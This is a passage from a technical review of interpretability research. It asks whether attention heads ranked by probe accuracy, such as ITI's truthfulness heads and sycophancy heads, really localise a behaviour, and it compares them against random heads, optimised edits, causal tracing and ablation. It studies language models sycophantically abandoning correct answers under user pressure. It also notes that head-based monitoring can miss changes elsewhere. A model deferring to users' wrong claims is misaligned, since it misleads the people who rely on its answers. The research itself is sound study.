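If an edit at almost any set of heads would succeed, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio. The edit's success is then almost no evidence for the claim, however much it changes the behaviour. To estimate the denominator, researchers must edit heads that the probes did not choose, which Li and colleagues did not do for ITI.

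### Random heads with ITI's own vectors

Wang and Veitch repeated ITI on Alpaca-7B, using 60% of the TruthfulQA questions for training. They kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Each training example contained a question, a true or false answer, and an unrelated question. The probes used each head's activations at the last token, when the model was about to answer the unrelated question.

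One experiment steered the 16 chosen heads at several strengths and graded the answers for truth and informativeness. For comparison, it also steered 16 random sets of 16 heads, using ITI vectors computed in the same way. Steering the chosen heads gave clearly higher combined scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

The p-value looks more precise than 16 draws can justify. If the chosen set beat all 16 random sets, a test based only on their ranking would give 1/17, or about 0.06. The reported p-value is much smaller, so it must depend on an assumption about how the scores are distributed, or on counting scores from several strengths separately. Still, the difference was large, and on this evidence alone the chosen heads look special.

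### Why this comparison favours the chosen heads

The comparison is biased towards heads with high probe accuracy, even though every set of heads received vectors made by the same recipe. The recipe works best at those heads because the ranking and the steering vectors come from the same activations.

ITI steers each head along the difference between two average activations, and with a limited number of answers, the measured difference is the real one plus noise. Suppose a head's 128 numbers vary independently and by equal amounts, and the classes are $d$ standard deviations apart. With $n_1$ true and $n_0$ false answers, the angle $\phi$ between the measured and the real direction is roughly given by

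$$\cos^2\phi \approx \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 128\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}$$

The same $d$ sets the best possible probe accuracy, $\Phi(d/2)$. A training set of 60% of the questions has about 1,570 true and 2,010 false answers, which gives these values:

| Best probe accuracy | Distance between classes ($d$) | Cosine between measured and real direction |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
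| 55% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 83% | 1.91 | 0.98 |

A cosine of 1 means the directions match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The vector is almost exactly right at a head with 83% accuracy, but mostly noise at a head with 52% accuracy. Many answers are rewordings of each other, so the true cosines for weak heads are probably lower. ITI also scales each push to the head's own standard deviation, so it pushes a head with a nearly random vector by as many standard deviations as a head with a good one.

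Wang and Veitch suggest this explanation. It differs from circular analysis because they tested the edits on new questions. The data used to choose the heads was also used to construct the edits, but not to test them.

More data would remove the noise but might not make the comparison fair. Adding a small vector $\theta$ to a head's activations has an effect roughly proportional to $g^\top Q\theta$. For a vector of fixed length, the best direction is therefore $Q^\top g$, which doesn't depend on the average activations for true and false answers. A head whose activations are the same for true and false answers could still be a good place to edit, but ITI's method would never find the right vector for it.

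### Finding the best edit for any set of heads

To compare heads fairly, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit available at each set. They paired true and false answers to the same question and trained the edit with IPO, a method for tuning models on preferences. Let $\pi_0$ be the probability that the original model gives an answer and $\pi$ the probability after the edit. For a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$, define

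$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}$$

Training minimises the average of $(m - 1/(2\tau))^2$. Wang and Veitch tried values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5, which give targets for $m$ from 5 down to 1. The edit should therefore multiply the odds of the true answer over the false one by a factor ranging from about 150 down to 2.7. A fixed target discourages larger changes that might make the answers less informative.

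They built the edit from LoRA, a technique that tunes a model by adding a small correction to a large weight matrix. In its simplest form, called rank 1, the correction needs only two vectors. One reads a single number from the layer, and the other determines what to write in proportion to that number. If $z_l$ is the joined output of all the heads in layer $l$, and $S$ is the set of heads that the edit may use, the edited layer is

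$$x_{l+1} = x_{l+1}^{\text{original}} + (a_l \cdot z_l)\sum_{h \in S} Q_{l,h}\, b_{l,h}$$

The vector $b_{l,h}$ corresponds to ITI's steering vector. Setting it to zero for every head outside $S$ confines the edit to the heads in $S$, because the edit can then act only through their output matrices. The factor $a_l \cdot z_l$ replaces ITI's fixed strength and varies with the text.

As an upper benchmark, they trained the same kind of edit with all 1,024 heads available. They describe this as fine-tuning the entire model, although it changes only the attention output matrices. This edit gave a nearly perfect trade-off between truth and informativeness, far better than ITI's. The result also undermines the case for editing only a few heads. Editing all the heads did worse in the ITI experiments, apparently because the vectors were poor.

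Optimised edits at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as the benchmark. But when Wang and Veitch optimised edits for the random sets of heads that had done badly with ITI's vectors, many of those sets did just as well. The large gap in the first comparison therefore came mostly from the vectors.

Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so they also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these matched the benchmark alone, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the same share held across the model, about 210 of the 1,024 heads would each be enough on their own, with a 95% interval from about 70 to 430. They can't each be the sole location of truthfulness. The other 19 heads fell short, so it did matter which head was edited.

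### What success at random heads leaves open

The strongest reply is that an optimised edit can create a behaviour at a head that never produced it. For example, a head might normally output zero but have an output matrix that can write to a direction later layers use. A trained edit could make this head supply the right answer every time, even though removing it from the original model would change nothing. Successful edits, whether at random heads or the chosen ones, therefore don't show whether the model normally uses the chosen heads.

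The edit also writes only to the given heads, but $a_l$ reads the output of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at one random head has 128 numbers for writing and 4,096 for reading, so it may pick up information about truth from a neighbouring head with an accurate probe. The experiment shows that many heads can produce the behaviour, but they may not hold the information needed to determine when to produce it.

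The best edits also all scored close to the same ceiling, so their final scores would look alike even if one set of heads needed a tiny edit to reach it and another needed a huge one. Limiting the size of the edits might have revealed a difference.

The chosen heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities that the model assigns to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes, but they caution that this is not rigorous evidence either. An advantage on these scores would make sense, since the probes also learned from fixed answers.

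These results cover only one model and one concept. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA may be unusually easy to produce by editing many different parts of the model, for example because the benchmark's true answers share a cautious style. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit cannot establish localisation by itself. The counterexample also matters for safety monitoring, because someone who watched only the 16 chosen heads could miss a change elsewhere that made the model less truthful.

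### Learned offsets in three other models

An earlier experiment supports the probe ranking somewhat more. In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) trained a constant vector for each head in a set, using at most 500 examples per task. They compared heads chosen by ITI's probe ranking with random heads on TruthfulQA, MQuAKE (reasoning from an altered fact) and CLUTRR (family relationships). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

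| Model | TruthfulQA, random | TruthfulQA, probe-chosen | MQuAKE, random | MQuAKE, probe-chosen | CLUTRR, random | CLUTRR, probe-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| Llama 2-7B | 46.6 | 57.1 | 71.9 | 73.8 | 88.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2-13B | 54.3 | 56.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 | 90.7 | 87.6 |

The probe-chosen heads outperformed random heads in all six comparisons on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE but did worse in all three on CLUTRR. They averaged 71.9%, against 69.4% for random heads. Much of this advantage comes from Llama 2-7B on TruthfulQA, and without that result the average gap is about 1.4 points. Yin and colleagues don't report how much scores varied across random draws, so the random heads' 46.6% in that comparison may reflect an unlucky set.

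Editing random heads also produced most of the improvement. Gemma-7B scored 31.5% on TruthfulQA without any edit. Relative to that baseline, editing random heads achieved about 94% of the gain from editing probe-chosen heads. The figure was 92% for Llama 2-13B and 63% for Llama 2-7B.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and Veitch. Yin and colleagues compared the two sets on multiple-choice questions and short exact answers, and Wang and Veitch had also seen a small advantage on multiple choice. The constant vectors could not adapt to the text, so the edit was less able to compensate for a poor location. The probe ranking may therefore help when the edit is simple and the task is to choose among given answers.

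### Locating facts by causal tracing

Choosing locations by a causal test doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied causal tracing, a method for finding the layers that carry a fact. Given a prompt such as "Paris is located in", the method adds noise to the model's representation of "Paris" until the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

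$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

Researchers had used causal tracing results to decide where to edit facts. Hase and colleagues tested this approach on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

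The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These figures slightly overstate the case because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left very little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

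"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that an edit at one layer can override information that the model stores in others. If so, causal tracing can find where the model carries a fact without showing where new information can replace it. One test made the edit more like tracing by training the model to recover a true fact from a noised prompt. This test showed the clearest relationship between tracing and editing, though it was still weak.

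The tracing method might have found the wrong layers, since nobody knows for certain where GPT-J stores a fact. Another localisation method can't settle this because, as *LACUNA* (2026) explains, comparing two such methods shows only whether they agree. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) avoided the problem by planting invented facts in known sets of weights in Qwen2.5-7B. A method for locating these facts was very accurate (AUROC 0.98). Yet the place where a fact was stored matched the better place to intervene in only 17 of 36 cases, because changing a small added set of weights worked better than changing the model's main weights 35 times.

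Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, also question whether locating knowledge in particular weights helps remove it. For steering, *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that, across 3,000 records, localisation added little to predictions of where an edit would work, and that the response to a small trial edit was a much better predictor.

### The same location, different responses to steering

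Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, looked for the source of sign errors in long calculations, where a model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, but gets everything else right. They studied five models on two tasks, matrix determinants and integration by parts. For every model and task, the preference for the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers in at least 70% of the errors.

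They then subtracted a direction associated with minus signs at a few of these late layers. On held-out cases, this flipped between 4% and 93% of the minus signs, depending on the model and task. Phi-4 was by far the hardest to steer, although its errors were among the most consistently late. "The last quarter" is a rough location, and all the models scored highly on it, so the study could not test whether more precise localisation predicts better steering. It does show that an edit can have little effect on one model in the same region where similar edits work on others.

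A successful edit is also easy to misinterpret. In Llama-3.3-70B, the edit corrected many wrong minus signs in determinants, but it also changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs to plus. The direction encoded something like "write a minus", with no evidence of a separate component for being wrong. A researcher who tested the edit only on errors might have claimed to have found where the model makes its mistakes.

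### When removing a chosen head changes nothing

Since an edit at any location can add a behaviour, removing the chosen heads seems a better test of whether the model depends on them. A large drop in performance would be evidence that it does. But no change wouldn't show that the heads are irrelevant, because other parts of the model may have compensated.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then compared the resulting drop in the score of the model's preferred next word with the layer's direct contribution to that score. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the contribution. Without compensation, one might expect it to be at least as large, because later layers would also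 lose information they needed.

After the removal, a later attention layer sometimes increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less once the layer promoting that word was gone. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that contributed 1 point would seem to contribute only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant, and say that important components may be more likely to be compensated for in this way.

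Models also compensate when a single head is removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this in several model families on ordinary text, especially in later layers. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes more than made up for the missing head. Part of it, possibly 30%, came from a scaling step before the model's output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Replacing a head's output with zeros can change this scaling a lot. For one head in Pythia-160M, it sometimes raised the score of the correct word even though the head had been promoting that word.

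This weakens some of the evidence against probe rankings, including Yan and Yao's finding that probe rank did not predict the effect of zeroing a head. If the model compensated most for its most important heads, their measured effects would be too small, and a real relationship between probe rank and importance could look weaker than it is. Compensation alone could make a modest relationship undetectable, though probably not a strong one.

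Steering can meet similar resistance. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that many layers in five of seven model families partly undo the previous layer's contribution, even in unedited models. The average cosine between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, which means the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one if they are equally large. The correction also grows with the strength of the earlier contribution, so the next layer may remove part of a steering vector. They did not find this pattern in Microsoft's Phi models, so it probably doesn't explain why Phi-4 was so hard to steer.

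A null ablation result can therefore have more than one explanation. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to report when someone had steered them. Removing the five most important heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. They concluded that no small group of heads was necessary, but noted that the result was consistent with self-repair.

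Removing several components together can help distinguish these explanations. In the study of sign errors, Agarwal and colleagues found that removing the minus direction from any one layer had almost no effect, except at the last layers of Llama. When they removed it from five layers of Qwen-2.5-72B at once, the wrong sign's lead on determinants fell by 2.52 points, more than for any of 40 random sets of five layers. Joint removal can still miss a behaviour that is spread widely. In Phi-4, they took the 15 layers that contributed most and replaced their output with averages, and the lead fell by only 1.34 points out of a typical 17.8.

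## Which behaviours are found and reported, and which are missed

Researchers choose which heads to test before they apply knockouts, steering or optimised edits. A behaviour must pass several steps before it reaches these tests, and each step excludes some behaviours or heads. The evidence about these losses is uneven because researchers seldom re-examine what they excluded.

| Step | What drops out | Evidence |
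|---|---|---|
| Collecting labelled examples | Behaviours with no clear opposite or no reliable grader | Inferred from how a few studies chose their topics |
| Training one probe per head | Signals spread thinly over many heads | Measured for five kinds of insecure code in one model |
| Choosing a token and a prompt | Signals that appear elsewhere in the text | Measured in a few models |
| Keeping the top K | Influential heads with poor probes | Inferred, since most low-ranked heads remain untested |
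| Writing up | Other functions of the chosen heads | Measured in a few cases |
| Publishing | Searches that found nothing | No direct measurement |

### Behaviours without a usable label

A probe needs two sets of examples that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. Yan and Yao chose five vulnerability types for which CodeQL had a validated check, so their study could not have included a flaw that no program can detect, however often the model writes it.

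Rare behaviours are also hard to study. When asked for ordinary code, Llama rarely wrote code with code injection or unsafe deserialisation vulnerabilities, so these types had only 400 training pairs each, compared with 1,723 for cross-site scripting. For the knockout tests, Yan and Yao added examples by telling the model to write insecure code. The model may use different heads when it writes insecure code on request than when it does so by accident.

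Screening narrows the examples further. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied how a user's wrong opinion changes a model's answer. They started with 2,476 multiple-choice science questions, leaving out subjects such as mathematics that need several steps of calculation. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly without the user's opinion, still found the right answer when its letter or position changed, and gave in when the user endorsed a wrong one. If the model gave in to several wrong answers, they used the one that had the largest effect on it. This screening makes a mechanism easier to trace, but the results describe the clearest cases of giving in.

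In the sycophancy study by Genadi and colleagues, 21% of Gemma's answers changed from right to wrong when the user objected, and 31% stayed right. Almost all the rest were wrong from the start, so nearly half of the dialogues fall outside the study's definition of sycophancy.

Behaviours that take a long conversation to appear, or that graders disagree about, are probably the least likely to reach a probe at all.

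### No heads for path traversal, 960 for certificate validation

When Yan and Yao probed Llama's 1,024 heads, none reached 65% accuracy for path traversal, while 960 (94%) did for improper certificate validation. The counts for the other three vulnerability types fell in between.

A researcher who reported every head with probe accuracy above 65% would report no heads for path traversal and almost every head in the model for certificate validation. Top-K selection hides this difference. With $K=48$, it returns 48 heads for each type, so the two lists look equally specific.

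Luck can't explain the 960 heads. Certificate validation had the smallest dataset, with about 79 validation pairs, and Yan and Yao kept whichever version of each probe did best on those pairs, which inflates the scores. Even so, a head with no information would have to score almost four standard errors above 50% to reach 65%. A more likely reason is that insecure code of this type can contain a giveaway, such as the argument `verify=False`, which turns the check off. The probes used activations averaged over the finished answer, so any head that responds to such an argument could reveal the label.

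Path traversal was still decodable from the model as a whole. Probes on the residual stream reached between 71% and 87% at the best layer for every vulnerability type. Weak signals in many heads can add up to accuracy of this kind. If $N$ heads have independent noise and each separates the classes by $d$ standard deviations, together they separate them by $d\sqrt{N}$. Under the formula $\Phi(d/2)$, this gives the number of equally accurate heads that a joint probe would need:

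| Accuracy of each head | Heads needed for 71% | Heads needed for 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 81 |
| 60% | 5 | 20 |
| 64% | 3 | 10 |

Real heads make overlapping errors, so the true numbers would be higher. MLP layers also write to the residual stream, and the path-traversal signal may come partly from them. In either case, a search through single heads finds none above the threshold, even though a probe on one layer can predict the label.

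The knockout maps for path traversal and certificate validation look similar. In both, heads that promote safe code and heads that promote vulnerable code are scattered across the model, with no cluster around the best layer for probing. But each map covers only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, however widespread the signal is. For path traversal, all 256 had probe accuracies below 65%. For certificate validation, Yan and Yao left out at least 704 heads with probe accuracies above 65%.

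Steering heads helped little with either type. On 70 path-traversal questions, steering the knockout-chosen heads reduced vulnerable answers from 23 to 19 but also reduced correct ones from 51 to 38. Steering the whole of layer 11 gave 20 vulnerable answers and 49 correct ones. Adding written warnings to the prompt gave 15 vulnerable answers and 36 correct ones, so the behaviour could change even though steering the heads gave little control over it.

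For certificate validation, unsteered Llama wrote only three vulnerable answers in 51, so steering had little to remove. Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B is a better test because it wrote ten without steering, and it still wrote ten with steering. However, the count of 960 heads is for Llama and may not hold for Qwen. On Llama, steering produced the largest reductions for cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialisation, which had intermediate numbers of readable heads. Across the five vulnerability types, the number of readable heads predicted poorly how much steering could reduce vulnerable answers, though five types are too few to establish a pattern.

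### Signals at other tokens and in other prompts

A probe can also miss a signal because of which token positions it uses. Suppose a head separates the two classes by $d$ standard deviations at one token of a $T$-token answer and carries no signal at the others. If the noise at different tokens is independent, averaging over the answer shrinks the separation to $d/\sqrt{T}$. A head with $d=5$ would give 99% accuracy at the right token but only 60% on the average of a 100-token answer.

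This may have hidden some heads for path traversal. It can't fully explain the difference between the two types, because a single argument can also disable a certificate check, and nearly every head reflected that flaw. Later tokens can attend to a revealing token and spread its signal through the rest of the answer.

Chen and colleagues show how much the prompt and the label matter. They took questions on which the model switches to a user's wrong answer when the user says something like "I believe the answer is (B)". At the last token of the prompt, they replaced one head's output with its output on the same question without the opinion, and measured how far the model moved back towards the right answer.

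In Llama-3.1-8B, two groups of heads had large effects. The first, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, is in the earlier layers and carries the user's stated opinion to the last token. The second, from layer 17 onwards, retrieves the answer the model is about to give, right or wrong.

They then trained probes on both groups. When the prompt stated the user's wrong answer, probes on the opinion heads decoded that answer easily but did not decode the correct answer well. When the prompt stated no opinion, they decoded neither answer well. The same heads could therefore rank near the top or near the bottom by probe accuracy, depending on which answer the probe was trained to predict and whether the prompts stated an opinion.

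The wrong answer could also be decoded from the retrieval heads whenever the user had swayed the model. Ranking heads by how well the wrong answer can be decoded from them would therefore mix retrieval heads with the heads that are specific to the user's opinion. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier studies for rarely separating heads that carry an opinion from heads that output an answer.

### How strong the evidence for "sycophancy heads" is

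After ranking the heads, Genadi and colleagues searched over how many top heads to steer and how strongly to steer them. Gemma-3-4B has 272 heads, so the 32 top-ranked heads whose attention they analysed are 12% of the total. They base their claim that only a few heads carry the signal on the map of linear-probe accuracy, where most heads score much lower than the best ones.

With small nonlinear probes, more heads had a strong signal. Genadi and colleagues suspect that some of these extra heads are only correlated with sycophancy, because steering with the nonlinear probes worked less well. But they took the steering direction from each probe's final layer, whose weights apply to the probe's own hidden units, not to the head's activations. There is little reason to expect that direction to work at any head, so the test doesn't show how many heads carry the signal.

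They compared several kinds of steering. The table shows the percentage of correct first answers that each model abandoned after the user objected.

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| None, with a prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |
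| MLP, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Gemma's MLP probes reached 97.3% accuracy, yet steering along their direction made the model slightly worse. In Llama, steering along the MLP probe direction did no better than steering in a random direction. The probe direction clearly mattered at Llama's attention heads, although steering in a random direction there produced about a third of the improvement.

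None of these tests steers randomly chosen heads along their own probe directions, so the table can't show whether the top-ranked heads were better targets than the rest. It does support steering attention heads over the other two sites, though the result for heads came from a search over both the number of heads and the steering strength.

The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, on which Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it. That difference could easily be chance. Llama's drop from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84 is much more convincing. On two other question sets, steering lowered the rate of abandoned correct answers by 0.9 to 7.6 percentage points, and on one of them the truthfulness prompt worked just as well for Llama.

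The same counts show that steering did more than reduce sycophancy in Gemma. It gave Gemma 18 more right second answers, 8 from keeping right first answers and 10 from correcting wrong ones. In Llama, all the improvement came from keeping right answers, and corrections fell from 20 to 18. "Resisting the user" therefore describes the change in Llama reasonably well, but less than half of the improvement in Gemma.

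The label also depends on the kind of pressure. Genadi and colleagues used an objection that names no alternative ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"). Chen and colleagues compared this kind of pushback with a user proposing a particular wrong answer. The two settings shared only four of their ten most influential early heads, and the early heads' effects correlated at only 0.27 between settings. Some of the heads specific to pushback seem to suppress the model's original answer. A set of heads found with one kind of pressure therefore can't represent sycophancy in general.

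### Sycophancy or agreement in general

An edit that makes a model agree less with false statements might also make it agree less with true ones. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this by prompting Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user says the Earth is flat in one prompt and round in another. On matters of taste, the user might prefer cats in one prompt and dogs in the other.

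Testing only one side of a topic can make a model look sycophantic when it isn't. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually rejected the opposite claim. Buchan called a topic sycophantic only if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, with average agreement of 93%.

Buchan then computed the average difference between activations before agreeing and before disagreeing, and added it to the residual stream at layer 8. Agreement fell by 89% on the sycophantic topics, by 14% on correct facts that had started at a similar level of agreement, and by 20% across all the correct facts. The edit also made the model less likely to confirm that the Earth is round.

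The 93% agreement appeared when the model was prompted to talk like a friend in casual conversation. With neutral wording, agreement on the same topics was only 5%, so there was hardly any sycophancy to remove. Yet with that wording, a weaker version of the edit lowered agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the casual prompt. A developer who tested the edit only on friendly chats would miss most of this damage.

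Buchan edited the residual stream of one model, so the result may not apply to single heads. Buchan suggests that heads might separate the two kinds of agreement better, but did not test this. The January study is mildly reassuring, since steering the heads didn't make either model much less willing to fix a wrong answer. But the user in that study never proposed the right answer, so the study did not test agreement with a correct user.

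The 2025 paper *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* treats agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true one, and praise for the user as separate behaviours. A probe trained to tell agreement from disagreement would group the first two together.

### From the best heads for a label to "truthfulness heads"

A probe ranking supports a statement like "these heads best separate true from false reference answers in TruthfulQA". The shorter label "truthfulness heads" suggests three further things that the ranking doesn't test: that the heads deal with truth in any text, that they do little else, and that other heads don't do the same job.

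In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) explain that they record every head because "the behaviour lives inside a few specific heads", which the experiment would have to show. They then rank the heads by probe accuracy, test the top 48 for hallucination and the top 24 for sycophancy, and keep those whose removal lowers the behaviour score. Testing the effect of removal is a better check than ranking alone, but the procedure could not have found a behaviour spread over 100 heads because it tests at most 48.

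They also report that hallucination and sycophancy use "nearly disjoint circuits" in MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model, with a separation score of 97.62%. But short lists rarely overlap. Their example lists four of the model's 272 heads for hallucination. Even if all 24 sycophancy candidates had been kept, four heads drawn at random would include only about 0.35 of them on average. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence for separate mechanisms. Their steering tests are more informative. In the larger Gemma-3-12B, steering one behaviour partly affected the other.

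Researchers do find other functions when they look for them. About a third of Gemma's top 32 sycophancy heads were also among the top heads for truthfulness, compared with about 12% expected by chance. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) describes an overlap between heads linked to hallucination and heads that help a model refuse harmful requests. Training the model to be more truthful weakened the refusal heads, and the model then complied with more harmful requests. Someone who knew the overlapping heads only as "hallucination heads" would have had no reason to check for this effect.

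Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to describe every head in GPT-2 Small without starting from a label. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer, found the ten learned features most closely tied to each head, and judged whether those features had a common theme. They found a common theme in only 14 of the 144 heads, and a theme with one or two exceptions in another eight.

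They warn that looking at only the top ten features can make a head seem to have a single role when it has several. If a tenth of a head's features served a second role, a random sample of ten would miss that role 35% of the time, and choosing the ten strongest could miss it more often. The true number of single-role heads could therefore be even lower than 14.

The count also depends on how broad a theme may be. One head had ten features that all tracked the surrounding context, and the annotator still gave it several roles because the contexts were unrelated. Another head, 10.2, both copies digits that appeared earlier and completes web addresses. Kissane and colleagues removed the heads in its layer one at a time, and removing 10.2 did the most damage on both tasks, so the evidence for its two roles doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of themes.

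A probe ranking gives an even narrower view, because it scores each head on only one label. The method of Kissane and colleagues looks for features that depend mostly on one head, so it misses behaviour that several heads produce together.

### Analysts' choices and unreported searches

Two researchers can also get different results from the same model because they make different reasonable choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 Small for circuits chosen by estimated causal effect. In the task, one of two people named in a sentence gives something away, and the model must name the other as the recipient. Mahale varied seven choices, including the ablation method, the success metric and the size threshold, using only options from published software.

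The plan, fixed before the main experiment, produced 15,840 usable combinations. Code described each circuit by its size and whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different descriptions 73.2% of the time. The most common description was a large circuit mostly in early layers (41.1%), followed by a small one mostly in late layers (28.5%).

Most of this disagreement comes from circuit size. The largest circuits, with 5,000 or more connections, all led to the same early-layer statement and account for about 87% of its occurrences. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the location still changed 27.1% of the time. For random circuits of equal size, it changed 38.2% of the time, so the method did find something real. But an analyst who tried several settings could often choose between two different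 locations.

The search returned no circuit for 52.3% of the combinations. The failure rate depended heavily on the measure of success: it was 0.3% with one measure and 77.9% with another. A researcher who published only the circuits that were found would make the search look more reliable than it is.

Mahale studied circuits in one model on one task, so these percentages don't apply directly to probe rankings. But probe studies involve similar choices, such as which token to use, how to split the data and how many heads to keep.

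Nobody appears to have counted how many probe searches end without a usable set of heads and go unpublished. *Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and points to rejected papers, the time it takes to write them and the lack of citations, but it gives no figures for interpretability. Some null results are published. Nwadike and colleagues reported one for their number game, and the empty result for path traversal appeared alongside four vulnerability types that gave the researchers more to report. If path traversal had been the only topic, the researchers might have turned to layers, lowered the threshold or dropped the project. It is reasonable to suspect that this happens often, but there is no direct evidence.

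### Why a probe ranking can still be useful

Ranking heads by probe accuracy saves a lot of computation. Probing every head on 160 answers takes 160 runs of the model, while knocking out each head separately on the same answers takes about 164,000. Testing only the top quarter of the ranking cuts the knockout runs to about 41,000. A team with limited computing power may reasonably accept missing some heads.

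The method can also lead to edits that work. Tripathi and colleagues tested MedGemma on 600 series of increasingly insistent false claims about patient records. The unsteered model gave in at some point in 570 of them. With steering, it held out longer in 551 and gave in sooner in 12. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for behaviours spread more widely through a model. Their results are also consistent with the possibility that other heads could have worked.

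Tests can also support broader claims. Eight of the ten most influential opinion heads stayed the same when Chen and colleagues switched to questions without answer letters, when the user proposed the wrong answer only after the model had replied, and when the user described that answer without naming it. This supports calling them heads for a stated opinion, at least in factual questions. Removing a small set of heads eliminated most of the sycophancy in Llama, but the signal was spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

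## Other selection rules and checks against selection bias

Researchers who want the attention heads that most influence a model's output can rank heads by that influence instead of by probe accuracy. They can measure it directly or estimate it from a few runs of the model. Each method has its own drawbacks, and a ranking by influence needs many of the same checks as a ranking by probe accuracy.

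### Measured and estimated influence

The most direct method is to ablate one head at a time and see how the output changes. Activation patching also changes one head at a time, but it needs pairs of prompts, such as one that produces the behaviour and one that doesn't, to measure how much of the behaviour a patched head restores. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measures this with the same kind of ratio as causal tracing, limited to values between 0 and 1. The limits simplify the statistics but can hide a head's negative effects or make it look more helpful than it is. A head that suppresses the behaviour scores 0, the same as a head that does nothing, and a head that helps on half the prompts and does equal harm on the rest gets a positive average.

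Ablation and patching each take one run per head for every prompt. Direct logit attribution needs much less compute. It calculates how much the vector a head adds to the residual stream would raise a target word's score if no later layer changed that vector. Gradient times activation multiplies the head's output by the gradient of the output score. This includes the effects of later layers, but only to first order. Joint search looks for the set of heads with the largest combined effect instead of ranking heads individually.

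| Selection rule | What it needs | Model runs per example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Labelled texts | 1 | Whether the model uses the signal |
| Ablating every head | Prompts and a score for the output | 1 per head | Heads whose loss the model compensates for |
| Activation patching | Pairs of prompts and a score | 1 per head | Heads that do the same thing on both prompts |
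| Direct logit attribution | Prompts and a target word | 1 | Effects that pass through later layers |
| Gradient times activation | Prompts and a smooth score | 1, plus a backward pass | Effects that appear only with large changes |
| Joint search | Pairs of prompts, a score and a size limit | Many, but not one per head | Other sets that work equally well |

The backward pass computes the gradient for all the heads at once, so the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of candidates as it does with ablation.

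### A worked attribution score

The effect of a small push at a head is roughly proportional to $g^\top Q\theta$. *COMPASS* replaces the gradient $g$ with a vector $u$ that is the same for every head:

$$s_{l,h} = u^\top Q_{l,h}\,\sigma_{l,h}\,\theta_{l,h}, \qquad u = W_U^\top\,(p_+ - p_-)$$

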